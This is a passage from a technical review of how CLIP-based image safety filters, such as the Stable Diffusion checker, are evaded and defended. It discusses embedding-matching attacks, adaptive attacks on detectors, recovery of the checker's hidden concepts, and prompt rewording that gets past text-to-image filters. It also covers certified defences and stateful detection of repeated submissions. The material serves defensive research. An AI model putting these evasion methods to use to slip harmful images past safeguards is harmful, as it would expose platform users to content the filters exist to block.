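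Krakover and colleagues tested the method on seven attacks against four ordinary image classifiers. The chance that a random attacked image scored higher than a random clean one averaged between 85% and 93%, depending on the classifier. It was only 63% to 86% for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose changes follow the edges of objects and look less like noise. The wording of the phrases mattered a good deal, and an obvious description of a noisy image was useless. The researchers chose phrases that performed well on a validation set, so the method needed more tuning than "zero-shot" suggests. They also don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which a platform would need.

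These attacks targeted other networks, so they were not designed to leave the CLIP embedding undisturbed. An adaptive attacker would add the detector's score to the search objective. That score is a weighted sum of cosine similarities and changes as smoothly with the pixels as the filter's own scores do. The detector therefore has the same weakness it is supposed to protect against, and its developers report no test of this. In the 2017 study, adaptive attacks bypassed all ten detectors, which suggests that this one might also fail.

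### What a proof can give

Only a proof can set a lower limit on robustness, and one way to get one is to bound how fast the score can change. A score s has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two images,

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the change, or the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. If a harmful image scores s and the threshold is τ, no change shorter than

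(s − τ) / L

can hide it. With several concepts, the largest of these radii counts for a harmful image, and the smallest (τ − s) / L for a harmless one.

To see how much protection this offers, take the budget of 0.01 from UnsafeBench. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.01 gives a change of length

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.88

An image that scores 0.25 against a threshold of 0.20 has a margin of 0.05. With L = 1, the safe radius is also 0.05, about one-78th of the 3.88 budget. Covering the whole budget would require an L of 0.013 or less. This is mathematically possible, because two unrelated photographs might differ by 0.25 per value, a total distance of about 97, and their scores could then still differ by more than 1 with an L of 0.013. However, it is hard to train a network that has such a small L and also recognises content well.

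LipSim, whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1, gives an idea of how much such a guarantee can weaken detection on unaltered images. In the gun test, it caught only 70.4% of unaltered gun images, while ordinary CLIP caught 99.1%. Its poor result under attack is consistent with its guarantee, which can never cover a radius above 2 because cosine similarities span at most 2. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of length about 12.

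Randomised smoothing avoids the need for a special network. The filter makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and takes a majority vote of the verdicts. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how much change such a vote can withstand. Suppose the filter blocks a share p of the noisy copies. A change of length r shifts the whole cloud of copies by r, and in the worst case the share it blocks falls to

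Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The majority still votes to block as long as this is above one half, which means that r must be less than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the safe radius is 0.32, one-twelfth of 3.88. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.0008, roughly a fifth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

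Using more noisy copies does not help much. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, and even if the filter blocked all of 100,000 copies, the defender could be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise would enlarge the radius, but to cover a length of 3.88 at p = 0.9, σ would have to be about 3, or three times the distance from black to white. Neither a person nor an encoder could recognise anything in a picture with that much noise.

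These proofs are valid, but they cover only tiny changes. An image outside the radius may still be safe, but the proof doesn't cover it. A guarantee up to a radius of 0.32 rules out very few attacks when attackers can alter a picture visibly.

### Proofs against patches

Patches allow a more useful kind of proof because they leave most of the image untouched. A defender can cover one part of the image at a time and run the filter on each masked copy. If one of the masks is sure to hide the whole patch, at least one copy will not contain it. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, applies this idea to classifiers using pairs of masks. A filter that only has to decide whether to block an image can use a simpler rule and block it if any masked copy scores above the threshold.

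The guarantee covers any harmful picture whose masked copies all score above the threshold. If an attacker adds a patch anywhere on such a picture, one mask covers the patch completely, and that masked copy is identical to the one the filter would have made from the original. The copy therefore scores above the threshold, and the filter blocks the image whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows.

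The defender must first assume a maximum patch size. For the 38-by-38-pixel patches that Zheng and colleagues used, a grid of 36 masks is enough to cover a patch in any position if each mask measures 69 by 69 pixels, which hides 9.5% of the image. The filter then has to encode 36 copies of every image. Using nine masks reduces this to nine copies, but each mask must be 100 pixels wide and hides a fifth of the image. The proof would not apply to a patch 50 pixels wide, which could sit where none of the 36 masks covers it completely. It also would not apply to two small patches in opposite corners, or to a faint change across the whole image.

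The guarantee does not cover pictures whose harmful part is small enough for one mask to hide, because the copy with that mask looks harmless even without an attack. The rule also makes false alarms more likely, since a harmless beach scene has 36 chances to cross the threshold. It helps attackers who want to cause a false alarm, because the patch stays visible in most of the copies and one high score is enough.

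### Combining detectors

If no single detector is reliable, a platform can run two and block whatever either one flags. The chance of getting past both is

P(evade A) × P(evade B, given that A failed)

Suppose an attack gets past each of two detectors 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, it gets past both 1% of the time. If the second detector fails whenever the first does, the attack still gets past both 10% of the time, so the second adds no protection.

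Detectors that share an encoder tend to fail together. LAION's NSFW detector and the Stable Diffusion checker both use a ViT-L/14 CLIP encoder. If an attacker changes a harmful picture until its embedding matches that of a harmless one, any detector that receives only that embedding must classify both pictures the same way, so adding more such detectors does not help. An exact match is hard to achieve, but Croce and colleagues needed only a rough one. They moved the embeddings of explicit images towards those of 16 harmless pictures, without any knowledge of the network on top of the encoder, and the share that the LAION detector caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. Re-centring the embeddings or switching off an encoder's reading heads would not solve this problem, because every detector would still receive the same altered embedding.

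Using several encoders is not enough to protect a detector if all of them are fragile. DreamSim combines two CLIP models with a third encoder trained without text, but it caught only 19.5% of attacked gun images and 5.4% of attacked explicit images. An attacker who has all three encoders can follow their combined gradient. Huang and colleagues also found that changes optimised against many encoders often work against one the attacker lacks.

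Croce and colleagues got a better result by pairing the LAION detector with a filter built on their FARE encoder, with either one able to reject an image. They dropped the "uncertain" group for this test.

| Detector | Neutral images passed | Explicit images caught | Neutral images passed under attack | Explicit images caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's NSFW detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
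| Filter with FARE encoder | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| Both together | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

(The pair flagged 10.4% of unaltered neutral images, slightly more than the 9.6% that the two separate rates could add up to, so the table contains a small inconsistency.)

The researchers got the 91.0% by attacking each detector separately and counting an explicit image as caught if at least one attack failed. They call this a lower bound because a real attacker would need a single change that fools both detectors. That reasoning holds only if each separate attack was as strong as possible, and the one on the LAION detector was not. When the researchers attacked that detector with full knowledge of it, it caught nothing. With that attack in the calculation, the pair would score no higher than the FARE filter's 82.8%, and that figure comes from an attacker who lacked the stored images.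 A proper test would attack both detectors together with full knowledge of each.

An embedding detector should be harder to evade when it is paired with a detector that has less in common with it, such as a fingerprint matcher, a text reader or a vision-language judge that does not rely on CLIP. Each detector presents the attacker with a different problem, but the attacker can still try to evade all of them in a single search.

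Blocking an image when either detector flags it also makes it easier for attackers to get harmless images blocked. Under attack, the pair passed 9.3% of neutral images, while the FARE filter alone passed 56.4%. Someone who wanted a rival's harmless pictures removed could succeed with about nine in ten. Requiring both detectors to agree before blocking would protect those pictures, but an attacker hiding harmful content would then have to fool only the weaker detector.

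## What filters in use have stopped and missed

A filter in use must handle whatever people request or upload, whereas researchers chose the encoders and attacks in the defence trials. Many of the filter's mistakes involve no attack on the encoder. The Stable Diffusion safety checker is again the best-documented case, because Rando and colleagues examined it soon after the model's public release in 2022.

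### The hidden concepts

Rando and colleagues soon uncovered most of the secret wording behind the checker's concept vectors, recovering 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, along with two of the three special-care concepts. Vectors can't be converted directly back into words, but anyone can run candidate words through the same public text encoder and check for a match. The researchers compare this to guessing a password from its stored code, which is hard if the password is random and easy if it is a common word. There are a limited number of common words for nudity and sex, so the researchers could find matches by searching lists of them.

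The researchers who recovered the wording of the checker's concepts later learned that LAION had already posted the concepts in plain words, in a repository that the checker's developers had not referenced. The list confirmed the recovered wording. It contained five special-care concepts, but the checker uses only three, and nobody has explained the difference.

The secrecy hurt defenders more than attackers. People who built applications on Stable Diffusion couldn't look up what content the checker covered, so they couldn't tell which other filters they needed. Rando and colleagues recommend that developers document their safety measures openly and keep a public list of known weaknesses, as software companies do for security flaws.

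### Missing subjects and false alarms

The most serious gap hidden by the missing documentation is that none of the 17 concepts covers violence. In tests by Rando and colleagues, violent pictures passed the filter even when they showed children.

The checker also blocks harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". With only 15 pictures, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 79%, but the difference from the other prompts is hard to attribute to chance.

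Rando and colleagues traced these false alarms to the embeddings. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the checker's "NSFW" ("not safe for work") concept. CLIP learned from web captions which words tend to accompany which pictures, so an image can score as similar to a concept because of such an association as well as because it shows nudity. The checker receives only one number per concept, which doesn't distinguish between these causes. A swimsuit scene probably already scores fairly close to the threshold, so a little extra similarity may be enough to block it. Some abstract images also scored close to the checker's concepts.

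### Harm in a small part of a busy picture

The checker is much weaker when explicit content fills only a small part of a detailed scene. In one of the researchers' examples, about half of such pictures passed, though nobody had altered any pixels. This happens because a single vector has to represent the whole image, including the street, the buildings and the sky as well as the explicit content.

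A simple model shows how this happens. Let a be the embedding that the explicit part would have by itself and b the embedding of everything else, both with length 1. Suppose that the encoder mixes them in proportion, with weight w on the explicit part. The whole picture's similarity to a concept vector c is then

(w (a · c) + (1 − w)(b · c)) / ‖w a + (1 − w) b‖

Take a similarity of 0.26 for the explicit part, 0.12 for the rest, and 0.5 between the two parts. With a threshold of 0.20, the results are:

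| Weight on the explicit part | Similarity of the whole picture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.260 | Blocked |
| 50% | 0.219 | Blocked |
| 30% | 0.182 | Passed |
| 10% | 0.140 | Passed |

The picture passes the filter once the weight falls below about 39%. A real encoder does not take a simple average and may give a striking detail more weight than its area would suggest. Still, the averaging model explains why a filter can reliably recognise explicit content by itself but miss the same content in a crowded picture.

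Rando and colleagues suggest splitting each picture into its components and checking each one separately. In the model, the region with the explicit part would then score 0.26 whatever surrounded it. They also suggest training the encoder further so that explicit content counts for more in the embedding.

A filter that scores the whole picture and nine regions has to encode ten images instead of one, and it has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Regions of the same picture have a lot in common, so the real increase would be smaller, but the developer would probably still have to raise the thresholds and lose some of the benefit of checking regions. Regions also lose context, so a bare shoulder on a beach may look more explicit once the beach is cropped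 out. Separate checks wouldn't stop the pixel attacks either, because someone who uploads a picture controls the pixels in every region.

### Accuracy on unaltered images

These examples show how the checker fails but not how often. Qu and colleagues measured its accuracy on the unaltered sexual images in UnsafeBench, along with that of the other detectors. They used the F1 score, which counts both kinds of mistake:

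F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Real-world images | AI-generated images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
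| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

The Stable Diffusion checker's score of 0.785 means that it makes about 55 mistakes for every 100 sexual images it correctly flags. Overall, it beat every trained classifier in the table, although its developers trained nothing. Only GPT-4V did clearly better, but it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images at the time, which made it impractical for large collections.

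The Stable Diffusion checker is meant to screen AI-generated images, but it makes about 75 mistakes on them for every 100 correct flags, compared with 40 on real-world images. Qu and colleagues looked at the images that the checker, LAION's detector and NudeNet got wrong. Artistic renderings and grids of several small pictures stood out among the AI-generated ones. They then made 153 variations of 17 harmful photographs, some in an artistic style and some arranged as grids. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally recognised fewer of them as the style grew stronger or the grid grew larger. This experiment did not include the Stable Diffusion checker, but grids could plausibly be hard for it for the same reason as busy scenes, since one vector has to represent several pictures.

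The F1 scores probably make all the detectors look worse than they would on a typical platform. Qu and colleagues collected their images by searching for harmful keywords, so even the harmless ones tend to resemble harmful ones. The ordinary images on a typical platform, such as holiday snaps and photographs of meals, would set off fewer false alarms.

A developer could also add the subjects that the checker leaves out, but detecting them is harder. Q16 had the benchmark's best F1 score on hateful images, 0.533, but missed 30.6% of them and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Neither detector flagged 58 of the hateful images, some of which showed well-known neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. Newer models may do better than GPT-4V, but adding a phrase such as "hateful symbol" with a similarity threshold is unlikely to be enough to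 catch such images.

### What a wider threshold costs

Loosening a filter's definition of a match makes it miss less, but research on scanning for known illegal images shows that this can have serious drawbacks. Some governments and companies have proposed that phones run fingerprint matching on pictures before a messaging app encrypts them. Two pictures match if the distance between their fingerprints is at most T, so raising T produces more matches, as lowering the threshold does in a similarity filter.

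Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, estimated how many pictures such a system would wrongly flag each day on WhatsApp alone. They assumed 4.5 billion pictures a day, WhatsApp's own 2017 figure, and a database of 100,000 fingerprints. They tested five fingerprint methods, each at a narrow, a medium and a wide threshold.

| Fingerprint method | Narrow threshold | Middle threshold | Wide threshold |
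|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| pHash, continuous version | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

With a narrow threshold, a fairly small change to a picture can move its fingerprint out of range. A wider threshold forces an evader to change the picture more, but also matches more unrelated pictures. Jain and colleagues conclude that thresholds wide enough to make evasion harder would probably wrongly flag more than a billion pictures a day. Three of the five methods exceed that number at the widest setting.

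The trade-off is worse because illegal pictures are rare. Jain and colleagues assume that one picture in 10,000 is illegal, or 450,000 a day. Even if PDQ caught all of them at the narrow threshold, fewer than a third of its flags would be right, because of the million false alarms. At the wide threshold, only about one flag in 3,600 would be right.

The system could instead wait until a person has several matches, as Apple proposed in 2021. Someone who shares 1,000 innocent pictures can expect about 0.2 false matches at PDQ's narrow threshold, and if the matches are independent, the chance of five or more is below one in 200,000. At the wide threshold, they can expect about 360 false matches. Requiring several matches therefore protects innocent people only at a narrow threshold, where altered pictures escape most easily. In a model by Jain and colleagues, offenders who altered their pictures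 were about as likely to reach the required number of matches as people who shared nothing illegal.

The estimates come from ImageNet photographs, and pictures in private messages may differ. They also assume a fairly small database of 100,000 fingerprints. With 500,000, PDQ's false-alarm rate at the narrow threshold rose about fivefold, to 0.11%. These totals don't apply directly to a similarity filter, which has far fewer concept vectors than a scanning system has fingerprints, though each vector covers a much broader range of pictures. The trade-off still runs in the same direction, because lowering the similarity threshold can only add to the harmless pictures that the filter blocks.

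### What secrecy adds

A company with its own servers can keep the encoder, thresholds and concepts private. The attacker then can't use the filter's gradients and must either prepare an attack on other models or learn from the filter's outputs. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that pictures altered with the help of public CLIP models passed two commercial classifiers of explicit images. A private filter is still harder to attack than a public one, since the attacker can't confirm success without submitting something. But secrecy doesn't prevent mistakes on unaltered pictures.

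An attacker who learns from the filter's answers has to make many submissions, and the company can watch for them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first defence of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Attackers who work only from a classifier's answers submit long runs of nearly identical pictures. The defence encodes each picture a user submits as a list of 256 numbers and stores the list. For each new picture, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar ones from the same user. If the average is too small, the company closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the limit so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures submitted in random order.

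The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against two standard attacks. One needed 14,720 submissions on average and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both rates are about one detection for every 51 submissions. The defence needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and clears its memory after each detection, so it was catching the attacks about as fast as it could.

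Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the defence forces an attacker to use a new account after each detection. Needing hundreds of accounts is a serious obstacle if each one requires a credit card, but much less of one if an email address is enough. Starting from a ready-made perturbation can also reduce the number of accounts needed. At one detection per 51 submissions, the reduction in submissions that Xu and colleagues achieved this way would lower the number of accounts from about 206 to 46, although their attack and images were different.

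Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence by transforming each picture before submitting it, so that the series of submissions looked less repetitive. These attacks still triggered at least a hundred detections on average. But the defence is a kind of similarity filter, with an encoder, a distance measure and a threshold, so an attacker can avoid detection by finding pictures that the classifier treats alike but the encoder places far apart.

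### Later defences against repeated submissions

A second weakness is that the defence keeps a separate history for each account. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that clearing the memory after each detection leaves most of an attack's submissions unflagged, so an attacker with several accounts can continue the attack. Blacklight instead breaks each picture into small pieces, computes a code for each piece and compares the codes with those from all users. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

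Those attacks were not designed to evade it. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that an adaptive attacker can adjust the size and direction of each change so that no two submissions are similar enough to match. The paper also notes that innocent submissions can be unexpectedly similar. A burst of holiday photographs, a popular meme or a series of security camera frames can all look like an attack. A company that lowers the similarity threshold to catch careful attackers will therefore wrongly flag more ordinary customers.

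In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to distinguish attacks from harmless runs of similar pictures, such as camera frames, by looking at the classifier's scores as well as the pictures. An attacker chooses each submission in response to the last answer, so the scores in an attack depend on one another over time. Camera frames may look alike, but their scores shouldn't show this dependence because nobody chose the frames in response to the classifier. The method first collects similar pictures with a deliberately loose limit, using random choices that the attacker can't see. It then discards the runs whose scores don't show the dependence.

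In tests, the method detected up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier defence. It also withstood an adaptive attack that had got past Blacklight. These results are a large improvement, but a 6% false-alarm rate is still high for a service that closes accounts. If the rate held for ordinary customers, the service would flag up to 60,000 of every million innocent runs.

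In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) describe attack software that learns from a system's responses to improve its attack and avoid detection at the same time. The software got past Blacklight even without being told when Blacklight had rejected a submission. They conclude that defences which react to suspicious behaviour are necessary but insufficient, and must also adapt.

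All these experiments used image classifiers, and harm filters would differ in some ways. A person who types requests into a hosted image generator gets a new picture each time and can't adjust the pixels of the last one, so the submissions would not show the usual pattern of tiny changes. On an upload platform, that pattern could appear, but so would many innocent near-copies. Records of submissions also can't reveal an attack prepared entirely offline, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A limit on submissions is therefore most useful when the filter's encoder is unusual enough that attacks developed on other models rarely work on it at the first attempt.

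### What real offenders do

Most of the attacks in earlier sections came from researchers, but the best evidence about offenders comes from underground advertising. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied more than 4,000 promotional images that criminals had altered to get sexual content past automatic detectors. The images led viewers to illicit services.

These alterations are much more visible than those in most laboratory tests. In their conference slides, Yuan and colleagues contrast the obvious distortions in the advertisements with the faint noise of typical adversarial examples. An advertiser doesn't mind if viewers notice the distortion, as long as the picture is still appealing and the message readable. Tests that limit changes to 0.01 per pixel therefore leave out much of what these offenders do.

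The collection shows that people with a financial motive do alter pictures to evade filters. It can't show how many offenders do so or how often they succeed, because it contains only the altered pictures that the researchers found. It also predates CLIP, so those advertisers faced other kinds of detectors.

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues concluded more broadly in 2022 that "real attackers don't compute gradients". They had worked with people in industry and could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders on computer networks, arguing that a real intruder has no access to the model's parameters and that outsiders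 can't submit test inputs.

Neither reason applies well to image filters, because the parameters of many CLIP encoders are public and upload platforms accept pictures from anyone. A better reason to expect few gradient attacks on image filters is that offenders have easier options. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 74.47% from simply rewording requests to image generators.

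Tsingenopoulos and colleagues disagree with Apruzzese and colleagues, writing that "real attackers will compute gradients after all". Their experiments show that attack software can use gradients to improve itself even when it sees only a system's answers. The two positions conflict less than the quotation suggests, because the experiments show what attackers could do, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues were describing what they had found attackers doing.

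The failure to find gradient attacks is also limited evidence that offenders don't use them. Investigators can recognise a crudely distorted advertisement, but a picture with an invisible change that gets it past the filter looks normal, so nobody has a reason to examine it. One person could also make a reusable patch that many others paste onto their pictures without computing gradients themselves. The evidence makes it likely that most evasion today is crude and takes little effort. It is weaker evidence of what offenders would do if a better filter stopped these methods.

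### A million uploads

How much evasion matters depends on how many offenders attempt it. Suppose a platform receives a million pictures, 10,000 (1%) of them harmful. Its filter detects 90% of harmful pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Without evasion, it catches 9,000 harmful pictures and wrongly flags 9,900 harmless ones. The false alarms outnumber the catches because there are 99 times as many harmless pictures as harmful ones.

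Now let some offenders use a method that always works, and assume that every offender uploads the same number of pictures:

| Offenders who evade the filter | Harmful pictures caught | Harmful pictures missed | Harmless pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 2% | 8,820 | 1,180 | 9,900 | 47% |
| 60% | 3,600 | 6,400 | 9,900 | 27% |

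If only 2% evade the filter, the platform would hardly notice even if the filter's robust accuracy were zero, and the filter would still be worth having for the other 98%. If 60% evade it, the same filter misses most of the harmful pictures, and nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong.

The share of offenders who evade the filter can also be misleading, because the most determined ones may upload the most. If the evading 2% uploaded 30% of the harmful pictures, the filter would catch 6,300 instead of 8,820.

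The platform could respond by lowering its threshold. Suppose 60% of offenders evade the filter, so it misses 5,400 harmful pictures it would otherwise have caught. If a lower threshold recovers half of these but raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the filter would catch 6,300 harmful pictures and wrongly flag 49,500 harmless ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

The platform would find it hard to tell that it had a problem. In a month with 60% evasion, the filter flags 13,500 pictures, of which 3,600 are harmful. In a month when nobody evades the filter but offenders upload only 4,000 harmful pictures, it flags 13,560, of which 3,600 are again harmful. The two months look almost identical in the platform's records, although the filter missed 6,400 harmful pictures in the first and 400 in the second.

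To tell the two cases apart, people would have to look at pictures the filter passed. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 65 harmful pictures in the first case and about 4 in the second.
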